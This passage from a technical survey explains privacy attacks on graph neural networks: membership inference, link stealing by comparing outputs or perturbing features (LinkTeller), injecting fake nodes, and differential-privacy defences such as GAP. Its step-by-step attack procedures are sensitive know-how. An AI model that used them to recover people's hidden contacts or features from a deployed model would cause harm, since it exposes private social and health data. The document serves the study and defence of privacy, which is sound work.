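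The choice of edges in the query may also inflate some of the measured advantages. When Khosla randomly sampled a tenth of Cora, the training nodes had 0.32 neighbours on average, compared with 3.9 in the full graph, while the test nodes kept most of theirs. An attack could therefore succeed partly by detecting that members have few neighbours, regardless of what the model memorised. When the query included all edges, which removes this difference, the attack's advantage against GCN fell from 0.86 to 0.33. Blending with non-members' data probably also contributed to the drop, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

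Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a measure that includes the sampling step. It starts from Bayes' rule:

```
odds of membership after seeing the model
    = odds before seeing it × P(model | member) / P(model | non-member)
```

If snowball sampling includes a well-connected person 90% of the time, the odds that they are a member are 9 to 1 before the attacker sees anything. If the developer releases pure noise instead of a model, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Noise added during training therefore cannot hide what the sampling method reveals. The measure limits the odds of membership and of non-membership separately, since either can be sensitive. For example, if a company trains a model on employees it has shortlisted for promotion, a non-member learns that they were passed over.

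They estimated the limits for GCN and GAT on Cora and CiteSeer, training 1,000 shadow models for each configuration. The risk depended more on the number of nodes in the training set and whether noise was added to the last layer than on the choice between GCN and GAT. Snowball sampling was riskier than random sampling on Cora but slightly safer on CiteSeer.

Including the prior odds often lowered the estimated risk. For a GCN trained on a snowball sample of a quarter of Cora, the median estimate for the last fraction in the formula peaked at about 60,000, while the odds of membership reached only about 450 to 1. The nodes whose presence changed the model most were also the least likely to be sampled.

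### Stronger attacks

An attack that fails may simply be weak. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, note that all earlier node-level attacks trained a classifier on the model's outputs. On images and other independent data, methods that compare a model's losses statistically had already overtaken such classifiers. They derived the best possible attack for a GNN and found that it needs more than the target node's own posterior. For a node v, the signal is

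```
signal(v) = loss(v) + Σ_u [ loss(u, with v in the graph) − loss(u, without v) ]
```

where u runs over the training nodes close enough for v's data to reach them. The attack compares this signal with its typical value in shadow models, and an unusually low value suggests membership.

Suppose node 1 in the three-node graph was in the training set along with nodes 2 and 3. Training then fitted the weights to nodes 2 and 3 with node 1's data in their aggregates, so deleting node 1 should make their predictions worse. This makes the sum negative, which lowers the signal. An attacker who looks only at node 1's posterior misses this evidence.

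The exact attack requires too much computation to run, partly because the attacker doesn't know which other nodes were members. A practical version, G-BASE, averages over plausible guesses and reuses one set of shadow models for every target. It clearly outperformed the classifier-based attacks, including on GCNs trained on Flickr, but it assumes that the attacker has the full graph from which the developer drew the training nodes. Still, the AUC near 0.5 in the 2021 experiments shows only that one simple attack failed against GAT and GraphSAGE, and a stronger one might succeed.

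### Defences

Olatunji and colleagues tested three defences that change what the user receives without changing the trained model. The first adds random noise to each class probability. The second randomly sorts the classes into a few groups and adds the same noise to every class in a group, which distorts the probabilities less. The third deletes all but a few of a node's immediate neighbours from each query before the model processes it.

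The defences were tested only on GCN, the most vulnerable model in the comparison. The table gives the attack's AUC, and its headings give the share of nodes whose predicted class the defence changed. The first column is close to no defence.

| Dataset | Plain noise, 0% changed | Plain noise, 10% changed | Grouped noise, 10% changed | Fewer neighbours, 0% changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
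| Cora | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| CiteSeer | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| PubMed | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| Flickr | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.680 | 0.500 |
| Reddit | 0.830 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.500 |

Deleting neighbours looks best on the dense graphs, where it reduced the attack to guessing without changing any predicted class. Recall was exactly 0.500 on both graphs, which suggests that the attack gave every node the same membership label. The attack model had learned from queries with full neighbourhoods, and an attacker who knew about the defence could train it on similarly reduced queries instead. The defence also makes every query more like a features-only query, which revealed more in the experiments of He and colleagues.

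He and colleagues added random edges to the training graph to blend each node's data with data from more people. When they added 20 times as many edges as the graph already had, the attack's accuracy against GraphSAGE on Lastfm fell from 0.687 to 0.584, but the model's own accuracy also fell, from 0.819 to 0.733. Extra layers also blend more people's data. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* reports that going from two layers to six reduced the attack's accuracy against GCN by 8%. However, plain GCNs lose accuracy as they get deeper.

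The other defence He and colleagues tested returns only the predicted class, without the probabilities. On Cora-full, this lowered the attack's accuracy against GraphSAGE from 0.767 to 0.537, barely better than guessing. However, their attack used only two predicted classes for each node, one from each kind of query.

An attacker can learn more by querying the model repeatedly. Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, make many slightly altered copies of a graph's features and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Predictions tend to be more stable for graphs from the training set. The attack reached an accuracy of up to 0.825, close to that of attacks that use the probabilities. Dai and Lu attacked models that classify whole graphs, but the same approach could be tried on single nodes. Withholding probabilities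 may therefore protect people less than the 2021 result implies.

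## What outputs reveal about edges, hidden features and labels

A membership attack examines one person's posterior. An attacker who compares two people's posteriors can also guess whether an edge joins them, because aggregation along an edge mixes each person's data into the other's representation. An attacker who can edit features or add a node to the graph can learn more.

### Comparing two posteriors

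In the three-node graph, node 1 has an edge to nodes 2 and 3, which have no edge between them. Node 1's feature vector starts 1.41 away from each of theirs, and theirs are 2 apart. One GCN aggregation shrinks the distance between nodes 1 and 2 to 0.81, between nodes 1 and 3 to 0.41, and between nodes 2 and 3 to 1. The connected pairs are still the closest, but nodes 2 and 3 have also moved together because the aggregation mixed node 1's features into both, so two people who only share a contact can look directly connected.

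*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced *link stealing* on this basis. The attack targeted transductive models, where a user submits only a node's ID and the model looks up the stored features and edges, including the edge that the attacker wants to find. In the hardest case, the attacker had only posteriors and scored each pair of nodes by the distance between the two nodes' posteriors. Against two-layer GCNs on three citation networks and five chemical graphs, the best of eight distance measures was one minus the correlation between the two lists of probabilities. Its AUC ranged from 0.635 on the chemical graph ENZYMES to 0.959 on Citeseer.

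To get a list of edges from these scores, the researchers grouped the distances into two clusters and predicted an edge for every pair in the cluster with the smaller distances. On Citeseer, this found 99% of the edges with a precision of 0.788, on a test set with equal numbers of joined and unjoined pairs. Applied to all 5.5 million pairs in the graph, the same rule would predict about 1.5 million false edges and fewer than 5,000 real ones.

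Attackers who already know part of the graph do better. Given half of the edges, they can train a classifier on pairs of posteriors, which raised the AUC to 0.973 on Citeseer and 0.882 on ENZYMES. He, Jia and colleagues compared the three architectures only for an attacker who had half the edges and everyone's features as well:

| Graph | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
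| Cora | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.883 |
| Pubmed | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.923 |
| ENZYMES | 0.891 | 0.766 | 0.747 |

On the other four chemical graphs, the three scores were within about a point of each other. On the citation networks, the attack did four to eight points worse against GraphSAGE than against GCN, although He, Jia and colleagues call the results similar. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own data apart from its neighbours' average, which probably makes the outputs of connected nodes less alike. If so, the design that made GraphSAGE vulnerable in Khosla's membership tests gives it some protection against this attack. Sampling may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Because this attacker already knows so much, the table is weak evidence of how the models compare when an attacker has only the posteriors.

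Returning only the two largest probabilities was a weak defence. The AUC of the attacker with half the edges fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS, a chemical graph.

### Where neighbours differ

Much of this signal comes from homophily. Suppose an attacker ignores probabilities and scores a pair 1 if the two nodes share a label and 0 if they don't. Let h be the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, and c the share of unjoined pairs with the same label. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

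```
AUC  =  1/2 + (h − c)/2
```

In Cora, h is 0.81 and c is about 0.18, which gives an AUC of 0.815. In Polblogs, a network of political blogs, h is higher, at 0.91. But the blogs fall into two classes of about equal size, so half of all unjoined pairs share a label by chance. That makes c about 0.5 and the AUC only 0.705. Zhou and colleagues measured the same two AUCs. If h is smaller than c, the AUC drops below 0.5.

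They also measured how well other quantities rank edges in undefended two-layer GCNs. They scored each pair of nodes by the inner product of the two nodes' vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

| Graph | Edges joining same-label nodes | Features | Hidden layers | Outputs | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 81% | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.815 |
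| Citeseer | 74% | 0.881 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.779 |
| Polblogs | 91% | none | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.705 |
| Wisconsin | 19% | 0.626 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.424 |
| Texas | 13% | 0.561 | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.347 |
| Cornell | 9% | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.316 | 0.422 |

The last three are networks of university web pages, where links mostly join pages of different kinds. On Cora and Citeseer, the raw features rank edges better than the model's outputs do, so an attacker who has the features gains little from comparing outputs this way. The scores also depend heavily on the similarity measure. A GCN's outputs on Citeseer scored 0.743 with the inner product, but 0.959 with the correlation that He, Jia and colleagues used.

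An AUC of 0.27 is unsafe even though it is below the safe value of 0.5. It means that joined pages have reliably less similar outputs than unjoined ones. An attacker who knows that links in the graph tend to join different kinds of page can reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.73.

The theory that Zhou and colleagues develop points the same way. Suppose nodes with the same label are joined with probability p and nodes with different labels with probability q, and let m be the chance that two random nodes share a label. The information that an edge and its two labels carry about each other is then at least

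```
2 m (1 − m) (p − q)²
```

Because the difference is squared, this lower bound is the same for homophily and for its opposite. A representation that keeps everything the edges add to predicting the labels provably keeps at least that much information about the edges. Using the graph at all therefore leaks some information about its edges. The bound on the leak is loose and assumes that labels are independent, which isn't true of real graphs, so it describes a tendency and can't certify a particular model.

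### Queries that leave out the edge

An inductive model answers queries about whatever graph the user submits, and attackers can't submit an edge they don't know about. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether the edges of the training graph leak anyway. Their attacker submits each node once, either alone or with the known part of its neighbourhood. The attacker also trains a shadow model on a similar graph to learn how the posteriors of linked nodes compare.

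The table gives the AUC of attacks on GraphSAGE. For an attacker who knows the features and the surrounding edges, the third column shows the best result without the model, and the fourth shows the best result with posteriors added.

| Graph | Posteriors alone, no edges in the query | Features alone | Best without the model | Best with posteriors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.859 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
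| Pubmed | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.781 | 0.692 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
| Amazon photo products | 0.877 | 0.813 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Amazon computers | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.866 | 0.930 |

Access to the model improves a well-informed attacker's results by 2 to 13 points. Submitting only the immediate neighbours was about as useful as submitting all nodes within two edges.

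When a query includes no edges, the posterior depends only on the person's features and the trained weights. The attack could therefore succeed because the weights have memorised particular edges, or because the model predicts labels well and joined people tend to share them (homophily). The results of a defence that returned only the predicted class favour the second explanation. The attack's performance fell by at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and hardly changed on the other four graphs. An attack that needs only class labels is mostly finding the edges that homophily makes likely. The attack did find some edges between people with dissimilar features, which an attack using features alone missed, but those people can still share a label.

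Wu, He and colleagues also tried making the output probabilities more even, which helped the attacker on most graphs. The smaller probabilities became large enough to carry information.

On sparse graphs, the attacker didn't need to know the model's architecture. On Cora, shadow models of four designs gave AUCs between 0.853 and 0.860 for queries without edges. On the much denser graph of Amazon photo products, replacing a GraphSAGE shadow model with a GCN lowered the AUC from 0.877 to 0.750.

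### Running the model on a guessed graph

An attacker with the trained weights can test a whole graph at once. Zhou and colleagues' MC-GRA attack starts from a made-up adjacency matrix with entries between 0 and 1 and runs the model on it. It then adjusts the entries until the hidden layers and outputs resemble the real ones the attacker has. Gradient matching works the same way, but compares gradients instead of representations. MC-GRA also uses an extra term to push each entry towards 0 or 1, and random noise to help the search avoid poor solutions.

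With the features and outputs of an undefended two-layer GCN, MC-GRA reached an AUC of 0.839 on Cora, compared with 0.781 for averaging the two similarity scores. The gain over averaging was much larger on the web networks, from 0.570 to 0.725 on Texas and from 0.373 to 0.672 on Cornell. But averaging is a weak baseline there, because reversing the ranking from the outputs alone would give 0.73 on Texas and 0.68 on Cornell, as good as the full attack. Both the reversal and MC-GRA rely on knowing that neighbours differ. On such graphs, Zhou and colleagues add to MC-GRA a preference for edges between nodes with different predicted labels.

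They then compared architectures and depths on Cora. The models in this table had no defence.

| Model | Layers | Edge AUC, features and labels known | Edge AUC, hidden layers and outputs also known | Model accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 2 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 79.2% |
| GCN | 4 | 0.892 | 0.895 | 66.1% |
| GCN | 6 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 24.8% |
| GAT | 2 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 63.7% |
| GAT | 4 | 0.869 | 0.957 | 73.5% |
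| GAT | 6 | 0.892 | 0.955 | 73.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 2 | 0.869 | 0.901 | 75.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 4 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 65.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 6 | 0.840 | 0.865 | 14.5% |

Averaging feature and label similarity, without any model, scores 0.849 on Cora, which is the baseline for these attacks. The six-layer GraphSAGE classifies papers about as well as random guessing among seven subjects, and the attack on it scores only 0.016 above the baseline. Attacks on the deeper GATs stand out, scoring more than 0.1 above it. With two layers, attack scores for the three architectures are within about 0.01 of each other when the attacker has all the available information.

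Zhou and colleagues suggest that more accurate models leak more, which fits the GATs but not the GCNs. The GCNs' accuracy fell from 79% to 25% with depth, as over-smoothing would predict, but the attack's AUC fell by only 0.013. Most of the attack's success against the GCNs must therefore have come from the features and labels that the attacker already held. One graph is also too little evidence to rank GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

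The MC-GPB defence penalises the model during training when similarities between hidden representations line up with the real edges, and it deletes random edges at every step. The next table shows results on Polblogs for several architectures, all trained with the defence. Each cell gives the results for two, four and six layers, and the AUC comes from ranking pairs by similarity, without MC-GRA's search.

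| Model | Edge AUC, hidden layers | Edge AUC, outputs | Model accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.724, 0.790, 0.810 | 0.705, 0.650, 0.650 | 83.0%, 82.2%, 51.2% |
| GAT | 0.901, 0.808, 0.839 | 0.654, 0.623, 0.650 | 85.5%, 88.0%, 87.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.816, 0.808, 0.813 | 0.779, 0.668, 0.652 | 70.1%, 86.9%, 80.1% |

Without the defence, the two-layer GCN scored 0.763 for hidden layers and 0.772 for outputs, so the defence brought only a modest improvement, and it lowered accuracy by about one point. The ranking of the architectures depends on what the attacker gets. Among the defended two-layer models, GAT leaked the most through its hidden layers and the least through its outputs, so an organisation that shares hidden representations with other services can't judge its risk by testing only the posteriors.

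The two tables cover different graphs and different attacks, so we can't tell from them what the defence does for GAT or GraphSAGE. The defence lowered MC-GRA's AUC against a two-layer GCN on Cora from 0.904 to 0.864 when the attacker had everything, and from 0.896 to 0.892 when the attacker had only features and labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty targets similarity, so an attacker who trains a different kind of edge detector might get around it.

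### Changing one person and watching another

Similar outputs are indirect evidence of an edge. If changing one person's features alters another person's output, the model must have passed data between them. *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this effect. Its example is a company where one division holds user features, while another holds the social network and trains a GNN for both. The first division submits the features of a set of users, and the second runs the model using its private edges and returns a prediction for each user.

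The attacker, who controls the features, does the following:

1. Submit everyone's true features and record the outputs.
2. Multiply one person's features by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, and submit everything again.
3. Subtract the old outputs from the new ones and divide by Δ. The length of the result for each other person is the influence on that person.
4. Repeat for every person, rank all pairs by influence, and claim as many edges as the attacker believes the graph has.

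The aggregation rule determines how large the influence is. Take one layer and look at the scores before σ or softmax. Let v be the node whose features change and u the node the attacker watches, with an edge between them. The changes in u's scores, divided by Δ, are

```
GCN:        x_v W / √(d_u d_v)
GraphSAGE:  x_v W1 / n            if u's n draws include v once, 0 if they miss v
GAT:        α_uv ( y_v + r (y_v · a2)(y_v − s_u) ),    y_v = x_v W
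```

In the GAT formula, r is the slope of LeakyReLU for the pair, a2 is the half of the attention vector that applies to the neighbour, and s_u is u's score vector. The first term in the brackets is the change in v's data, and the second arises because that change also alters v's attention weight. Both terms are multiplied by α_uv, so v's weight in u's aggregate scales the response, as it does in GCN and GraphSAGE. If no edge joins u and v, that weight is zero and so is the response.

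The sizes of the responses in the three-node graph look like this, with identity matrices for the weights and the GAT attention vector from the earlier example:

| Node changed | Node watched | GCN | GraphSAGE, all neighbours | GraphSAGE, node 1 draws only node 3 | GAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
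| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GCN's fixed weights reveal every edge and also the relative degrees of the two nodes it connects. When an attacker changes node v, neighbour u's response divided by v's own response is √(d_v/d_u), where d is a node's degree counting its self-loop. When node 2 is changed, the ratio for node 1 is 0.41/0.50, or 0.82, so the attacker learns that node 1 has one and a half times node 2's degree.

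GAT's weights differ by direction, so an edge can be almost undetectable in one direction, like the one from node 2 to node 1. An attacker who tests both directions would still find it. An edge would be hard to find only if its weights in both directions were very small.

In GraphSAGE, a neighbour that the layer didn't draw has no influence. Sampling also makes influence harder to measure if the service draws new neighbours for every query. If the first query draws node 2 for node 1 and the second draws node 3, node 1's output changes for a reason unrelated to the attacker's edit, and dividing by a small Δ magnifies the difference. With Δ at 0.01, an accidental change of 1 would look like an influence of 100. The attacker would have to make larger edits or average over many queries. However, if repeating the same query gives different answers, the attacker can infer that a person has more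 contacts than the layer draws. A service that uses all neighbours when answering queries, as the GraphSAGE models of Wu, He and colleagues did, loses the protection that sampling gives.

With two layers, a response no longer proves an edge, because nodes 2 and 3 now influence each other through node 1. In a two-layer GCN with identity weights, changing node 3 moves node 2's output by 0.37, while changing node 2 moves node 1's by only 0.34. The pair without an edge ranks higher because node 3's feature vector is longer than node 2's. Dividing each response by the changed node's effect on its own output fixes the order here, giving 0.40 for the pair without an edge and 0.82 for the pair with one. Wu, Long and colleagues prove that in a GCN with k layers, nodes more than k edges apart have no influence on each other. They give no guarantee about the ranking of closer nodes, and rely on experiments.

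Those experiments used GCNs, mostly with two layers. The targets were 500 random nodes at a time, either users of the streaming site Twitch or proteins, from graphs that the model hadn't trained on. The Twitch model had trained on Spanish users and predicted whether a streamer uses explicit language. These are the percentages when the attacker knew how many edges there were, next to those for comparing posteriors by correlation:

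| Graph | Precision, influence | Recall, influence | Precision, similar posteriors | Recall, similar posteriors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitch, Russia | 71.8 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Twitch, France | 84.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Proteins | 89.5 | 91.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These are precision figures on realistic numbers of unconnected pairs, so they are much stronger evidence than an AUC on a balanced test set. The comparison somewhat favours the influence attack on Twitch, because when a model returns two probabilities per person, the correlation between two people's lists can only be 1 or −1. It can't rank pairs beyond "same side" and "opposite sides". The proteins have many labels each, so this limitation doesn't apply to them, but comparing posteriors still found almost nothing there.

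A wrong guess about the number of edges shifts the balance between precision and recall. When attackers claimed a quarter of the true number on these three graphs, at least 95% of their claims were correct, and they found about a quarter of the edges. When they claimed four times the true number, they found at least 98% of the edges, but about one claim in four was correct. The attack was less reliable on Flickr, where claiming a quarter of the true number gave an average precision of 64% for random users, with large differences between runs, and 15% for users with many neighbours.

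Wu, Long and colleagues point out that a service could watch for the attack, since few honest users submit the same people hundreds of times, slightly altering one person each time. It could also limit the number of queries. Rounding the outputs would hide very small responses, but attackers could make larger edits. Softmax gives some accidental protection, because a posterior already close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the scores change.

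### Adding a node

The attacker in *LinkTeller* can edit other people's features. Most people on a social network can edit only their own, but they can open a fake account and send friend requests. In *Devil in Disguise*, Meng and colleagues (2023) attack GNNs by adding nodes to the graph. Because GNNs combine neighbours' data, this works if the service includes the new nodes when it answers queries.

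Suppose the attacker creates node 4, sets all its features to zero and joins it only to node 2, whose features are (0, 1). After one layer, node 4's aggregate contains nothing but node 2's data:

| Model | Node 4's aggregate |
| --- | --- |
| GCN | (0, 0.41) |
| GraphSAGE | (0, 0) for its own half, (0, 1) for the neighbour half |
| GAT | (0, 0.50) |

GraphSAGE copies the target's features exactly, however many contacts the target has. In GCN, the copy shrinks as the target's number of contacts grows. If node 2 had 99 contacts besides node 4, GCN would give it a weight of 0.07, and node 4's output would depend mostly on the model's biases. In GAT, the weight depends on how the target's attention score compares with the score for the attacker's all-zero features, so some people would be more exposed than others.

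The attacker sees node 4's posterior but not its aggregate, so the posterior doesn't directly reveal the features. It shows roughly how the model classifies someone with the target's data, which in a graph with homophily is a guess at the target's label. In a two-layer model, the target's contacts also affect the posterior.

An attacker who can see person A's posterior can also use an added node to test whether A is joined to person B. They join a fake node to B alone and then change the fake node's features. In a two-layer model, data travel at most two edges, so the change can reach A only if A and B are joined. If A's posterior changes, the edge exists, and the attacker doesn't need a ranking or a guess at the number of edges. GCN uses every edge, so the test should always detect an existing edge if the outputs are precise enough. With GraphSAGE, the test can miss the edge if the model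 doesn't sample B for A or the fake node for B. GAT can make the change hard to detect by giving either of them a tiny weight. The test requires B to accept the fake node as a contact.

### Hidden features and labels

An attacker who wants to infer a hidden feature needs a query that uses the real value without showing it, as when a transductive service looks up stored records by ID. If attackers know everything else about the graph and have the weights, they can compute the posterior for each possible value and see which one matches. The aggregation rule affects how much these posteriors differ. Suppose the hidden value is a 0 or 1 in a person's own record. In a one-layer GCN, its effect on the person's scores is the corresponding row of W divided by the number of contacts plus one, so with nine contacts it is a tenth of that row. In GraphSAGE, the effect is the full row of W2 however many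 contacts there are. In GAT, it depends on how much attention weight the person's node gives to itself.

That attacker knows an implausible amount. With a few classes, a posterior contains only a few numbers, while a record may have dozens of features, and the aggregate mixes them with other people's. If a contact-tracing model returns a single risk score, a high score could come from the person's age, a contact's infection or a combination of causes. This fits the finding of Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues that black-box access generally reveals little more about hidden features than filling them in from the known ones. In a graph with homophily, the features of a person's contacts are often a good enough guide to the hidden ones.

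Labels leak more directly, because the model is trained to predict them. Accuracy on unseen nodes is how often a user who submits a person's record gets that person's true label. For the Amazon photo products, Wu, He and colleagues report 93.5% for GraphSAGE, 85.9% for GAT and 85.5% for GCN, against 79.0% for a network that ignores the edges. On Cora, GraphSAGE got 77.3%, GCN 76.3% and GAT 73.7%, and the network without edges got 74.7%. Using the graph therefore revealed much more about the photo products' labels, but almost nothing more about the labels of Cora's papers. For an attacker who already has the neighbours' labels, the relevant baseline is a majority vote among them, which this comparison doesn't include.

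## How the aggregation rule sets the cost of protective noise

Adding noise to posteriors, queries or gradients stopped some of the attacks described so far but barely hindered others, and such tests cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, but the noise it requires lowers accuracy. It needs more noise when one person's data can change a result more, and in a GNN that influence depends partly on the aggregation rule.

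### What the guarantee covers

Call two datasets G and G′ *adjacent* if they differ in one protected item. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent G and G′ and every set S of possible results,

```
Pr[ M(G) in S ]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[ M(G′) in S ] + δ
```

The *privacy budget* ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, one person's data can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and up to about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

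*GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of privacy for graphs. *Edge-level* privacy hides whether one edge exists, while *node-level* privacy hides a person along with their features, label and edges. Edge-level privacy is enough only where features and labels are not sensitive, so it is not enough for contact tracing.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is *DP-SGD*, which computes a gradient for each example, shortens (*clips*) any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients and adds noise in proportion to C. This works when each person's data affect only one example. In a two-layer GNN where everybody has ten contacts, one person's features can enter up to 101 predictions (their own, their ten contacts' and those of up to 90 contacts of contacts), and so change up to 101 clipped gradients. Daigavane, Madan and colleagues (2021),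 in *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks*, conclude that the standard methods either don't apply to GNNs or produce inaccurate models.

### How far one neighbour can move an aggregate

A quantity's *sensitivity* is the largest change that one person can cause in it. The bounds below use only the three aggregation formulas and the triangle inequality, and do not come from any of the cited papers.

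Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, and replace one neighbour's vector x_j with x′_j, leaving the edges alone. The two vectors are at most 2 apart, so node i's aggregate moves by

```
GraphSAGE (mean):  ‖x′_j − x_j‖ / d              at most 2/d
GCN:               ‖x′_j − x_j‖ / √(d_i d_j)     at most 2/√(d_i d_j)
GAT:               ‖Σ α′_ik x′_k − Σ α_ik x_k‖   at most 2
```

Here d is the number of neighbours, while GCN's d_i and d_j also count the self-loops. GAT's weights add up to one, so its aggregate has length at most 1, and two such aggregates are at most 2 apart. Having more neighbours doesn't lower this bound, because the new vector can change the weights so that it receives nearly all of the total.

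With ten neighbours, the bound for the mean is 0.2. For GCN it is 0.18 if the neighbour also has ten contacts, and 0.43 if node i is the neighbour's only contact. GAT can come close to its limit. If every node has a single feature with the value −1 and one neighbour's changes to 1, the mean moves from −1 to −0.8. If GAT's attention vector multiplies the neighbour's feature by 5 and ignores the node's own, the changed neighbour scores 5 and every other node scores −1. The changed neighbour then gets 98% of the weight, and GAT's aggregate jumps from −1 to 0.95.

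A standard formula sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise at √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε times the sensitivity, or 4.84 times the sensitivity when ε is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁵. At those settings, hiding one neighbour in one aggregate would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97 in every entry for the mean, 0.88 for GCN when both people have ten contacts, and 9.7 for GAT. By comparison, the mean and GAT aggregates have a length of at most 1.

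The mean's advantage depends on having many neighbours. People in the Chinese contact graph had about two contacts each, so the bound for the mean is 1. Sampling can also remove the advantage, since a GraphSAGE layer that samples one neighbour has a sensitivity of 2. GraphSAGE keeps the node's own vector separate, so replacing node i's features can change that half of the aggregate by up to 2, compared with 0.18 in GCN.

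One person also affects several aggregates. If a person has ten contacts, and none of them has any other contacts, then each contact's neighbour mean in GraphSAGE is this person's vector, so the ten means together can move by 2√10, or about 6.3. GAT's aggregates can move about as far. GCN's aggregates can move by a total of about 1.4. This total can't exceed 2, however many contacts the person has, because no eigenvalue of Â is larger than 1 in absolute value.

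GCN therefore needs the least noise of the three if the edges are public and only the features are private. Node-level privacy also requires hiding a person's edges. Removing those edges changes the degrees of all the person's contacts, which alters GCN's weights up to two edges away.

### Noise in the aggregates

GAP adds its noise to the aggregates. It separates aggregation from training, so that it needs the edges only once:

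1. Train a small network on the features and labels alone, and use it to compress each person's features into a short vector. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. For each person, add up their neighbours' vectors.
3. Add Gaussian noise to each sum and scale the result to length 1 again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to reach people further away, using the noisy vectors from the previous round.
5. Store the results and train a classifier on them without using the edges again.

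Under edge-level privacy, removing a directed edge changes one sum by at most 1. The cost in ε depends on the number of rounds K and the noise level σ, but not on the number of training steps:

```
ε  =  K / (2σ²) + √( 2K ln(1/δ) ) / σ
```

Two rounds of aggregation at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ need noise with a standard deviation σ of about 1.8, which is small next to a sum over 200 neighbours but large next to a sum over two. Under node-level privacy, a person can affect up to D sums, where D is a cap on the number of neighbours, so the noise must grow by a factor of √D, or tenfold for a cap of 100. The classifier and the compressing network must also be trained with DP-SGD, since they use private features and labels.

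Sajadmanesh and colleagues chose a sum for GAP because a sum's sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. The sensitivity of the mean and of GCN's rule does, and because that number is private, using either would take up part of the privacy budget. Dividing by the number of neighbours also has no benefit here, as it shrinks the signal as much as the sensitivity. GAT doesn't fit GAP's design because its weights change with every training step, while GAP computes its aggregates only once.

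The table gives GAP's accuracy, in per cent, on networks of Facebook users, Reddit posts and Amazon products.

| Method | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAP without noise | 80.0 | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| GAP, edge-level, ε = 4 | 76.3 | 98.7 | 83.8 |
| GAP, node-level, ε = 8 | 63.2 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Private network that ignores edges, ε = 8 | 50.2 | 81.5 | 73.6 |

Reddit, where posts have 209 neighbours on average, lost the least.

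*Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2023) disputes the node-level figures. It argues that GAP may release the aggregate of the person it is meant to hide, in which case all of that person's neighbours may differ too. The paper calculates that GAP's noise is therefore too small by a factor of 2(D+1), or 202 when the cap D is 100. With the noise corrected, GAP reached only 29.1% at ε = 8 on a version of the Reddit data with more classes. The objection matters most where a service publishes predictions about people in its own training graph, because GAP's noise is set to cover a person's effect on other people's sums, not on their own.

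Xiang and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that releases a private vector for each person. Suppose a classifier uses these vectors and predicts a class as often as it really occurs. With C classes, its precision for that class is at most

```
( e^ε + δ (C − 1) ) / ( C − 1 + e^ε )
```

For ten classes and ε = 2, this limit is about 45%. It exists because the definition of privacy requires different people's vectors to look alike, which makes them harder for a classifier to tell apart.

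In tests by Sajadmanesh and colleagues, a simple membership attack on GAP with the original node-level noise had an AUC of 0.53 on Facebook at ε = 16, compared with 0.82 without noise. At that budget, the formal guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about nine million, so by itself it provides almost no protection.

### Noisy gradients from capped neighbourhoods

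The method of Daigavane and colleagues instead adds noise to the gradients:

1. Limit the number of neighbours, and build one small subgraph for each person from that person and the neighbours who remain.
2. Draw a random batch of subgraphs.
3. Compute the gradient for each subgraph and clip it to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add noise in proportion to the number of subgraphs that one person can appear in.
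5. Update the weights and repeat.

If a person can appear in their own subgraph and at most ten others, replacing that person can change 11 clipped gradients instead of one, so the noise must be 11 times as large as for independent records. Ordinary GraphSAGE sampling doesn't limit these appearances, so a well-connected person can still be used in many predictions.

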